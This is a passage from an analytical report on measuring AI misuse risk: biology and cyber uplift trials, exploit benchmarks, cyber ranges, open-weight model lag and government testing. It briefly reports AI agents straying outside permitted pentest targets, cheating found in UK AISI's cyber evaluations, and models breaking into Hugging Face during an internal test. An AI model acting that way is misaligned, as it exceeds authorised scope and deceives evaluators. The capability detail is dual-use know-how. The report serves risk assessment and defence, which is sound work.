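Zhang and colleagues used models from the same period as Active Site's, so a difference in model quality can't explain why one trial found a large effect and the other did not. The tasks are a better explanation, because a person answering a written question only has to give the right answer, while a person in the lab also has to carry out every step in a sequence. If a model helps with one step but the novice usually fails at the next, overall success barely rises, and a trial of 150 people would be unlikely to detect the change.

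Novices also struggle to notice bad advice. Active Site's participants got usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but in molecular cloning the models often gave them wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents, mistakes an expert might have caught. The group with models asked for materials sooner than the control group, yet was no more likely to ask for the correct ones.

Some skills are easier to learn by watching, and participants both with and without models rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Models can examine photographs of an experiment, but 40 percent of the participants with models never uploaded any. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models came to think them less useful, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped.

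More training in how to use the models might have improved the results, but the evidence is mixed. UK AISI reports that in its internal laboratory studies, novices could succeed at hard tasks when using a model, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. That could mean the model helped, or that the keenest participants both asked more questions and worked harder. In Active Site's trial, heavier use of the models did not clearly predict success at cell culture, the only task at which enough people succeeded for Hong and colleagues to check.

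The laboratory result is most relevant to novices working alone. It is less reassuring about people who already have laboratory skills or a partner with them, because they may mainly need the kind of help that models gave in the trials on paper.

### Trials in cybersecurity

The first large trial in cybersecurity found no clear effect from AI tools, though larger effects would be less surprising in this field because attackers can apply a model's advice directly on a computer. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes the randomised trial, which UK AISI commissioned. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people who represented lower-skilled attackers attempted challenges in network operations, operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Half of them had AI tools.

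The uplift was not statistically significant, and people almost never succeeded at the harder challenges even with AI. But a few months later, RAND researchers compared AI agents with humans and judged that AI as of April 2026 made offensive skills far more widely available than the language models of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). The later study did not repeat the trial, so it doesn't show how much better the same 157 people would have done with the newer AI, but it does show that a reassuring result can go out of date within months.

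A trial published in November 2026 found a large effect among people with some experience of penetration testing, the authorised search for weaknesses in a computer network. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, paired 40 participants, mainly by experience, and randomly gave one person in each pair an AI coding agent. Everyone had eight hours to test an identical practice network. Experts scored each weakness the participants found by its severity.

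People with the agent scored 66 on average, against 27 for those without it, and did better in 18 of the 20 pairs, although the highest individual score went to someone working without AI. Thirteen of the 20 people with the agent found weaknesses in the internal parts of the network, compared with three of those without it. The confidence interval for this 50-percentage-point gap runs from about 20 to 70 points if we ignore the pairing, so the effect is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few people.

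The agent also worked on the network once by itself. It scored 76, above the average for people who had its help, but it never got into the internal network. Yu and colleagues conclude that people and AI can go further together than either can alone, but one solo run is weak evidence that the agent does better with people than by itself.

Fifteen of the agent's 20 users strayed outside the permitted targets at least once, compared with two people in the control group. This would worry a company that hires testers, but it adds little to the estimate of misuse because a criminal has no permitted targets to respect.

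| Trial | Participants | Result with and without a model | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, written protocols | Non-experts | Odds ratio of 4.7 | 2.8 to 7.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues, computer-based biology | 57 novices | About 17% and 5% accuracy | Odds ratio of 2.63 to 6.87 |
| Hong and colleagues, laboratory biology | 153 novices | 5.2% and 6.6% completed the core tasks | Ratio of 0.24 to 2.62 |
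| RAND, cybersecurity | 157 people representing lower-skilled attackers | No clear uplift | Not statistically significant |
| Yu and colleagues, penetration testing | 40 people with some experience | Mean scores of 66 and 27 | Higher score with AI in 18 of 20 pairs |

### Models that age during the trial

Paskov and colleagues interviewed people who had worked on 16 studies between them, seven of which dealt at least partly with worst-case misuse. The interviewees' most distinctive problem was that the systems they were testing kept changing. A developer may update a model or its filters without telling anyone, whereas a drug stays the same throughout a clinical trial. One interviewee who was planning a cyber experiment noticed that what appeared to be the same model had begun to refuse far more requests.

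Developers also release new models while a trial is running. Active Site's participants gained access to GPT-5 on day 28 and to Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. This is realistic, since an attacker would also switch to a better model, but it means the trial measured the effect of access to a changing set of models. The results came out six months after the last session, and by then better models were available.

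The interviewees mainly suggest that developers guarantee researchers a fixed version of a model for the length of a study. This would make the result easier to interpret, but the model will be even older by the time the researchers publish. The interviewees also suggest piloting trials with AI agents in place of people, which could reveal badly designed tasks before anyone pays human participants. Another suggestion is to study staggered product launches, in which some customers get a model before others. That could work well for ordinary office tasks but is much less promising for weapons, because hardly any customers will be attempting anything relevant.

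An old trial can still be useful because knowing both how a model scored on benchmarks and how much it helped people gives researchers some basis for judging what a higher score might mean. One trial provides only one data point, though, and Paskov and colleagues advise basing policy on several studies with different designs.

### Control groups that already use AI

A trial needs a control group that works without AI, and people who can do this are becoming harder to find and supervise. If people in the control group secretly use a model, the two groups become more alike and the trial underestimates the uplift. One interviewee said this is less of a problem in drug trials, where the control group probably can't get the drug.

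Active Site blocked AI tools on the laptops it supplied and on its network, but four of the 76 people in its control group admitted in exit surveys that they had occasionally used AI for study. Leaving them out did not change the conclusions. The interviewees also recommend separating the groups physically and offering an amnesty at the end, so that people can admit to breaking the rules without losing their pay. However, tighter control makes the setting less like the way people really work.

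METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids the problem by giving everyone a model. The pilot randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 to make a piece of AI training software run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This method suits settings where everyone uses AI, but it measures only the gain over an older model, so misuse testing would still need a fixed baseline. The people Paskov and colleagues interviewed also want researchers to agree on standard baselines and to state which tools the model is replacing.

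### Participants who are not attackers

Researchers can't recruit terrorists, so they study students and professionals, who have different motives and work under different limits. Active Site's participants could not do homework, ask anyone for help or carry on after eight weeks. A determined attacker could do all three, which suggests the trial understated what novices can achieve. But Active Site also supplied a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, and it split the work into separate tasks. A real attacker would have to obtain everything and join the steps together. Nobody knows how these differences together affect the measured uplift.

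Participants' skill with AI also affects how much a model helps them. An interviewee from an AI company expected little uplift in someone who had never used generative AI, and much more in the same person six months later. Suggested remedies are to measure this skill when recruiting, balance it between groups and train everyone before the trial. For misuse trials, I would add a group of people who are very good at using models, because the attackers who matter most may not be average users.

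Each trial also tests only one or a few routes to harm, so a model that doesn't help with the chosen tasks may still help with another approach. The interviewees suggest asking specialists before the trial how well its tasks represent the real threat, and recording what they would conclude from each possible result.

### Effects too small to see

The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants, which is enough to detect a large effect but often too few to detect a modest one. Researchers would need about 320 people in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from Active Site's 6.6 percent success rate to 13.2 percent, using the conventional standard of significance. Those 640 people would be more than four times as many as Active Site had in total, and each would need to spend weeks in a laboratory.

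Researchers can learn more from the same participants by scoring each step as well as the final result, as Hong and colleagues did. But step scores may make a model look more dangerous than it is if it helps many people to begin and nobody to finish. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees also want organisations to build shared libraries of tasks, which would spread the cost and make trials easier to compare.

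Studies also have to be published before they can be compared, and three of the 16 were never expected to come out, for security or commercial reasons. The interviewees propose that specialist advisory boards decide how much detail is safe to release, and that readers with clearance get fuller reports. Active Site's board of biosecurity, virology and national-security experts authorised publication of its trial. One board member represented the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that helped fund the trial, although the funders had no authority over its design.

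The United States does not yet have official guidance on how to run these trials. NIST's November draft, SP 2400-801, is titled *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, where "SI" is the government's new term for AI. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027, so researchers who start trials before then will have to choose their own baselines, sample sizes and reporting rules.

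## Testing for cyberattack capability

In cybersecurity, testers can test a model without human participants, because an agent with a terminal can attack a computer by itself. They use three levels of test. Short tasks check single skills. Exploit benchmarks score how far a model gets in writing code that takes advantage of a known software flaw. Cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks, require the model to complete a whole chain of attack steps.

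### How software marks the results

Testers can grade most cyberattack tests automatically because a computer can check whether an attack succeeded. In the simplest design, they hide a string of characters, called a flag, where the model can read it only after breaking in. The model passes if it submits the right string. Written biology tests rarely offer such a check, since a protocol can satisfy a grader and still fail in a laboratory.

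Automatic marking makes it easy to repeat a task many times and to compare models released years apart. But a correct flag shows only that the model obtained it, not that it used the skill being tested. In July 2026 UK AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a person still has to examine how a model succeeded. The software also records only what its designers thought to measure, and most designers have not measured whether a real security team would have noticed the attack.

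### Short tasks on single skills

In a capture-the-flag task, the model gets access to a small, self-contained target system and has to find and exploit a weakness in it. UK AISI's suite covers skills such as web security, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). The suite had 96 tasks by July 2026, and UK AISI uses 70 of them for comparisons with older models. It sorts the tasks by the experience a person would typically need to complete them, according to its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

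| Level | Typical background | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical work, but little knowledge of security | 18 |
| Apprentice | About 1 to 3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

A model usually gets five attempts at each task, and its score is its average success rate. This set has only eight expert tasks, so each is worth 12.5 percentage points of the expert score, and small differences between leading models mean little.

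CAISI's CTF-Archive works the same way. It consists of 285 difficult challenges from a cybersecurity platform at Arizona State University, and the score is the percentage that a model completes. The benchmark is public, so outsiders can check the challenges, but models may have seen them in training.

Neither set measures whether a model can carry out a long attack. Each task contains a weakness that someone planted or selected, and the model can stop as soon as it has the flag. A real attacker has to decide where to look, combine many such successes and recover from mistakes made hours earlier.

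### From a known flaw to a working exploit

Many software flaws only make a program crash. A flaw is much more dangerous if an attacker can use it to run code of their choosing, but getting from a crash to that point often takes great skill. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, measures how far a model gets in that process. It uses 41 flaws discovered since 2023 in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser.

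For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. Software then checks for 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to running the attacker's own code. There are 656 of these capability flags across all 41 flaws, and CAISI reports the share that a model captures.

Partial credit lets the benchmark distinguish between models even when none produces a full exploit. Anthropic found that every language model it compared could reach or trigger the flaws, so testing only whether a model can cause a crash would no longer separate them. But a model that captures five easy flags on every flaw scores about 31 percent without producing a full exploit, while another could earn the same score by fully exploiting 13 flaws and capturing no flags on the rest. The second model would be far more useful to an attacker,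 so readers also need to know how many full exploits each model produced.

The benchmark does not measure whether a model can discover a flaw, because the patch shows it where to look. Discovery and exploitation can develop separately. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had become better at identifying flaws but remained substantially behind Claude Mythos 5 at exploiting them. All 41 flaws also come from one piece of software, V8, so success on them may not carry over to other targets, such as an office network's login system.

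### Attacks on a simulated network

A cyber range tests whether a model can link these skills. Experts build a network of simulated machines and services with weaknesses that form a chain. UK AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four separate sections. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

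The model starts with access to the network, a set of tools and, in recent tests, a budget of up to 100 million tokens. Evaluators report both the average number of steps it completes and how many of its attempts, usually ten, reach the end. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, averaged 22 steps and finished three of its first ten attempts. The other seven must have averaged about 18 steps, little more than halfway.

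The number of steps a model completes doesn't show why it stalled. UK AISI points out that the model may lack the skill for the next step or may be unable to sustain a plan for so long. The difference matters for misuse because a human partner could supply a plan more easily than a rare technical skill. Starting the model inside the network also leaves out the work of getting in, which may be easy or very hard depending on how careful the organisation is.

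### Results from April to July 2026

UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* described a clear advance over earlier models. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 percent of attempts at expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached a similar level the same month. It scored 71.4 percent on expert tasks, against 68.6 percent for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. That gap is too small to show which model was better, because Mythos Preview's own reported score differed by more than four points between the two evaluations. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, though UK AISI later reported three of ten.

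UK AISI then received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment that the earlier version had failed to complete, in three of ten attempts. A test result therefore applies to the version tested, and it can become outdated when the developer updates the model without renaming it.

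CAISI's tests of the same two models show why one type of task isn't enough. GPT-5.5 scored higher than Mythos Preview on CTF-Archive, 71 percent to 66, but much lower on ExploitBench, 41 percent to 57. A company that tested only short tasks might have concluded that GPT-5.5 was at least as dangerous as Mythos Preview, while one that tested only exploits would have concluded that it was less dangerous.

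GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June. CAISI measured it at 39 percent on CTF-Archive and 21 percent on ExploitBench. On The Last Ones it kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled.

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and the British and American institutes tested it together before its weights became public. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it above GLM-5.2 but significantly below the leading American models. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps on The Last Ones, compared with 28.5 for the leading models, and completed it in one of ten attempts.

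The gap was wider on exploits. Kimi K3 captured 32 percent of the flags on ExploitBench, while the leading American models, which are unnamed, scored 76.2 percent on average (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). None of Kimi K3's exploits could run an attacker's code, but the leading models produced exploits that could for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

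| Model | ExploitBench | Average steps on The Last Ones, out of 32 | Attempts finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 57% | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21%; 24% in the joint assessment | 11 | None |
| Kimi K3 | 32% | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Leading US models in July | 76% | 28.5 | Up to 7 of 10 |

The assessment of Kimi K3 was preliminary. Because of how the model was hosted, the institutes could run only a selection of tests, and CAISI's estimate of its overall cyber ability rests on ExploitBench alone. One success in ten attempts is consistent with a wide range of true success rates. Even so, that success shows that a model anyone can now download is able, at least occasionally, to take over a small, weakly defended network without human help.

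### The newest models

By the autumn, The Last Ones was no longer hard enough to test leading models. UK AISI built a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* that experts spent five months on it and designed it with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Unlike the earlier range, it contains no planted route for the attacker. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the network had been through threat modelling and a review of its security design, so the model had to find a way in that the designers had missed.

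GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. With samples this small, the large gap between Sol and the two Astra models is much better evidence of a real difference than a gap of one or two successes would be. Using the same 95 percent interval as before, 12 successes in 12 attempts imply a true success rate of at least about 76 percent.

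The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes, however, that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching the network. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were also off, so the result doesn't apply to the public version.

A week later, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported on the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. On three new ranges with stronger security than the older ones, the model matched Claude Mythos 5, which represented the closed frontier in June. Kimi finished one range, Doing Life, in three of ten attempts and Mythos in two, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Neither finished Zero Energy.

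Moonshot had said in October that it had reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's offensive cyber abilities, as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported. In the British test, the model's remaining abilities were still comparable to those of one of the strongest closed models of four months earlier. This doesn't prove that the reduction failed, because nobody outside the company has published a test of the model without the reduction.

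Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across its internal cyber tests. These results are useful for tracking the company's own models, but they can't be compared with those from Zero Energy, where UK AISI has so far reported results by name for only a few systems.

### The growing length of tasks

UK AISI also tracks growth across successive models in the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task.

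In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. The revision raises the implied yearly growth in task length from about 2.8-fold to almost sixfold. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, but leaves open whether they mark a lasting acceleration.

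The trend doesn't depend on any single model. The February estimate of the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. METR's results for software tasks imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months, which makes it less likely that the cyber trend is a quirk of UK AISI's tasks.

The exact lengths are much less certain. UK AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so they can't measure further improvement.

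The low token budget also makes the measured lengths too low, though it keeps them comparable over time. I therefore trust the trend's direction and rough speed, but not a forecast that a model will manage, say, a 40-hour attack by a particular month.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

The lag between closed and open-weight models is the time that defenders have to prepare. In July 2026 UK AISI put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The two ends of the newer estimate come from different kinds of test. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed like closed models released four months earlier, but on a cyber range called The Last Ones it performed like one released almost seven months earlier. UK AISI gives the second comparison less weight because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks. It also made no special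 effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

In October, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed models in cyber capability. The estimate, in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used an index that combines several cyber tests. Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March, at 157, and GPT-5.5 from April, at 162. The best closed models had reached 171 by then. Mantell and Stewart (2026) caution in *The Epoch Brief* that some scores come from only a few tests.

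The two estimates are closer than they look. UK AISI compares the release dates of similar models, whereas Epoch AI compares the best open model available in October with earlier closed models. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August but delayed releasing its weights by two weeks (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Counting from August instead of October would give a lag of about four to five months. Similarly, Kimi K3.1 Pro came out four months after Mythos 5, and its weights followed a month later.

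The gap in ability between open and closed models can change even when the lag in months is constant. If task length doubles every 4.7 months, a model four months behind can handle tasks a little over half as long as the frontier model can, and a model seven months behind can handle tasks about a third as long. If progress speeds up while the lag stays the same, the open model falls further behind in ability even as it becomes more dangerous in absolute terms. For example, the best open model failed every attempt at the Zero Energy range, which the best closed model always completed.

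Open models can also be much cheaper to run. At advertised prices in July, a full 100-million-token attempt on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. An attacker could buy about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts would help if the model failed unpredictably, but not if it always got stuck at the same step. DeepSeek generally made less progress than even Sonnet 4.5.

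### Networks with nobody defending them

The most serious objection to the range results is that nobody was defending the network. The Last Ones has no security staff, no defensive software and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm, so a clumsy attack scores as well as a stealthy one. In a well-run company, someone might respond to the clumsy attack by disconnecting the affected machine within minutes.

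Even a small chance of detection can matter over a long attack. Suppose a model would always complete 32 steps if left alone, but defenders have a 5 percent chance of noticing and stopping it at each step. It would finish about 19 percent of its attempts. If the chance were 1 percent, it would finish about 72 percent. We can't determine from the range results which of these is more realistic, because detection isn't part of the score.

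UK AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable business networks once somebody had given it access. It said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network. The finding is still worrying because many organisations have nobody watching their networks at night, or at all, and a test without defenders is more realistic for them.

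Newer ranges address part of the objection by including real-time antivirus software and machines with up-to-date security fixes. Kimi K3.1 Pro got past the protections in some runs. Zero Energy has no planted route, which removes another artificial advantage. But software defences differ from a team of people who can investigate an odd event and change the network during an attack. UK AISI has said it plans to test models against active monitoring and real-time response, and those results would be more informative than another perfect score on an unmonitored network.

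The tests can also underestimate what an attacker could do with the agent. The agent works alone on a fixed budget, while a criminal group could guide it, correct it and give it better tools. In the penetration-testing trial by Yu and colleagues, people working with an agent often reached parts of the network that the agent didn't reach on its own.

David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, holds the most sceptical view. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, he described evaluators as "very far away" from measuring whether a model can do something dangerous in a real environment. That is fair, although Zero Energy has since narrowed the gap. He also said that public cyber benchmarks were "totally saturated" by the end of 2025. This is too sweeping, because in July 2026 the leading models still failed to produce a full exploit for about half the flaws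 in ExploitBench, a public benchmark.

### Evidence from real software

Tests on widely used software are in some ways less artificial than tests on a cyber range. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had built working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser, at about $1,000 each. Developers had already published fixes for the flaws but had not yet delivered them to users (Lee, 2026, *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*). Firefox has more than 200 million users, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

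Epoch AI attacked no one in this controlled test, but the target was a real product that skilled engineers maintain. The result shows that at least one open-weight model can do more than solve puzzles written for a benchmark. It also shows why the lag matters in practice, because by August the ability was in a model whose weights Z.ai had released and could not recall.

An exploit is only one part of an attack, as the AI researcher Nathan Lambert notes about the Firefox result in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). An attacker would still have to expose victims to the exploit, avoid detection and do something harmful with the access.

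Lambert had argued earlier in the autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had leaked in April, because GLM-5.3, a model at a similar level, had been available for over a month with little visible change. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, which some people called "Black October", followed in late October. Lambert largely stood by the argument but became nervous about it, and thought "fine" might be the wrong word for the costly adjustment ahead.

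I think the episode supports neither complacency nor the most alarming predictions. A month without a disaster is weak evidence of safety, because attackers need time to adopt a new tool and victims often take months to discover a break-in. GLM-5.3 also scored somewhat below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index. But a surge in disclosures doesn't measure harm either, because many come from people looking for flaws to repair, and a model that speeds up their search would produce the same surge.

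The most direct evidence that models can get into real systems came by accident, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during the internal test in July. The break-in shows that a real organisation's defences don't always stop a capable agent, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often they would.

### What defenders learn from the same scores

A high score on a cyber test also measures how useful the model could be to a security team, which has to find the same weaknesses that an attacker would use. Zero Energy is an unusually clear example because its designers tried to build a secure network and did not deliberately leave a route in, but the model found one. If the network had belonged to a real company, a similar run with the owner's permission would have been a security audit, and $50 would have been a very low price for it, even with the head start.

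In July 2026, engineers at UK AISI described using frontier models to search their own research platform for configuration mistakes. UK AISI also says that cyber defenders have reported significant advances in finding vulnerabilities with recent models, and the NCSC has published advice on using models this way.

Defenders have some advantages that a range score doesn't reflect. They can give a model their source code and a full map of the network, and run it for weeks without having to hide. They may also get the strongest closed models months before an equivalent open one appears. A security team can use that time to run the new model against its own systems and fix the vulnerabilities it finds.

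But finding a flaw helps a defender only after someone has fixed it and everyone affected has installed the fix, whereas an attacker can use it at once. The Firefox result came from this delay. An organisation that takes three months to install updates would use up most of a four-month lag protecting itself against a single round of discoveries. A security team can therefore use a test score to judge how quickly it needs to work. A model that halves the time needed to find flaws will do little for a company whose slowest step is installing fixes.

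The results also help organisations decide what to fix first. After testing Mythos Preview, UK AISI recommended regular security updates, strict access controls, careful configuration and thorough logging. These measures are well established, but the networks that models could reliably take over in spring 2026 were those without them. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NCSC went further after Zero Energy and called on organisations to reassess their resilience. That advice makes sense even for companies that already do the basics well, because Zero Energy's designers had also followed good practice.

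## Government testing for national security

A private company could in principle run almost any of the biology and cyber tests described so far, but governments add knowledge that companies can't get. Their intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories know which obstacles have stopped real weapons programmes and how foreign hackers break into networks. Without that knowledge, a private team has to guess which stage of an attack to test.

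Governments can also hold that knowledge lawfully. They have staff with security clearances, secure computers and the power to decide who sees what. They also have their own reasons to test models from rival countries, whose developers are unlikely to ask the US or UK government for an assessment.

### What "national security" covers

The published mandate of CAISI, the US testing centre, includes several kinds of national-security work. One is testing models for misuse in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Treating misuse as a national-security issue changes this testing little, because a model that helps a criminal write an exploit would also help a foreign spy, and the centre uses some of the same tests as other evaluators.

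NIST also gives the centre jobs that have little to do with misuse: assessing the capabilities and adoption of foreign models, looking for backdoors (hidden ways into a system) in adversaries' models, and guarding against foreign regulation that NIST considers burdensome. A backdoor in a Chinese model would be a serious security problem for anyone using it, but it wouldn't show that the model could help someone build a weapon. Readers of a government assessment therefore need to check whether it covers misuse or one of these other subjects.

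Specialists from other agencies join the centre's evaluations through the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce. Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* (2026) lists the taskforce's members as the Department of Energy and ten of its national laboratories, the Defense Department, Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. The Defense Department's participants include the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's own.

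The government is also a customer. On 5 June 2026 President Trump issued memorandum NSPM-11, which directs the national-security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). An agency that wants to use a model has a stake in the test result, much as the developer does.

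### Nuclear and radiological testing

Outsiders cannot write a realistic test of nuclear weapons knowledge. US law treats information about weapon design as secret from the moment anyone produces it, a principle known as "born secret". A company that wrote its own test might create secrets it had no right to hold. It also couldn't mark the answers reliably without help from someone with clearance.

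Anthropic therefore turned to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Since April 2024, NNSA specialists have tested Claude models for nuclear risks, partly in a top-secret environment. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 confirms that the agency ran nuclear and radiological tests but does not disclose the results.

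More is public about a classifier that Anthropic, NNSA and the national laboratories built together to separate worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, such as a student's questions about reactors. NNSA could not share classified examples, and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations. So NNSA supplied a list of warning signs that it could safely disclose, and Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and tested it on artificial conversations.

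In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the classifier was 96 percent accurate in preliminary tests. On the artificial conversations, it caught 94.8 percent of the harmful ones and raised no false alarms. If both figures come from the same test, about three-quarters of the test conversations must have been harmful, because the only errors were harmful conversations it missed. Almost all real conversations are harmless, so the accuracy figure is a poor guide to how the classifier performs in use.

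The rate of false alarms matters more. Suppose a million people ask about nuclear topics and 100 of them mean harm. The classifier would catch about 95 of the 100. If it also flagged 1 percent of the harmless conversations, Anthropic's reviewers would have to find those 95 among roughly 10,000 false alarms. Anthropic saw some false alarms in real use, when events in the Middle East prompted people to ask about nuclear weapons, and cleared them with a further stage of review.

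Even a perfect classifier would not show how much the model knows. Readers also cannot tell what nuclear result would make Anthropic act, since the company dropped nuclear and radiological weapons from its policy in February 2026. The public evidence shows that government specialists examined the models and helped build one safeguard, but it is not enough to judge the danger. There is even less public evidence on radiological weapons, with no published score from these tests for either the models or a dedicated safeguard.

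### Access by agreement

CAISI's access to closed models depends on agreements with their developers. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reported that when CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, it had already renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the Trump administration's priorities. The agreements cover five developers. Neither announcement included Meta or Nvidia, which both develop advanced models.

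NIST expects the agreements to encourage "voluntary product improvements". A developer can therefore learn about a weakness from government testers and release the model anyway. The public may never find out because, as the Congressional Research Service points out, the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

Microsoft signed a similar agreement with the British institute at about the same time. In *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, Microsoft argues that combining the governments' expertise with its own experience of running AI on a global scale will make it easier to manage risks to national security and public safety. That is plausible, and it also gives a company a reason to cooperate when the law doesn't require it, because the company gets specialist testing that it would struggle to buy.

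### Chinese models and the missing American reports

Governments can test an open-weight model without an agreement with its developer. Partly for this reason, the US centre has published far more about Chinese models than about unreleased American ones.

Such assessments are a sensible job for a government. American companies could run the same tests, but few people would trust a company's assessment of a competitor's model. CAISI isn't neutral either, since its mandate includes tracking international competition and ensuring US dominance of technical standards. Its assessment of Kimi K3 is more credible because UK AISI took part. The two institutes also found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out attacks. That finding matters mainly for people who use Kimi K3 through Moonshot's service, because anyone who downloads the model can try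 to remove its safeguards.

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out a new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a fight inside the White House over who reviews the most powerful models and how much the public sees.

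On 30 June, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to two White House officials about the reports. In the *CAISI Letter* (Senator Budd's office, 2026), he asked them to allow the centre's research to be published and argued that more of it would help American developers. He also credited the centre with showing the public how Chinese models compared with American ones.

If there was a pause, it was only partial. The centre published an assessment of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released a week after the Journal's story, and then its joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July. NIST also lists a later assessment of another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, as well as guidance on handling incidents during training and testing and November's draft guidance on uplift trials.

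But every model that the centre has assessed by name in its listed reports since June is Chinese, and American models appear only for comparison. This fits a restriction on reports about American models better than a general ban. The Associated Press reported on 8 November that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and the list is partly consistent with that too, because it shows no model assessment after the one on GLM-5.3. Alternatively, the centre may have had no American report ready, or a developer may have refused permission. Either way, the US government has told the public more about Chinese models than about the strongest American ones.

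### Executive Order 14409

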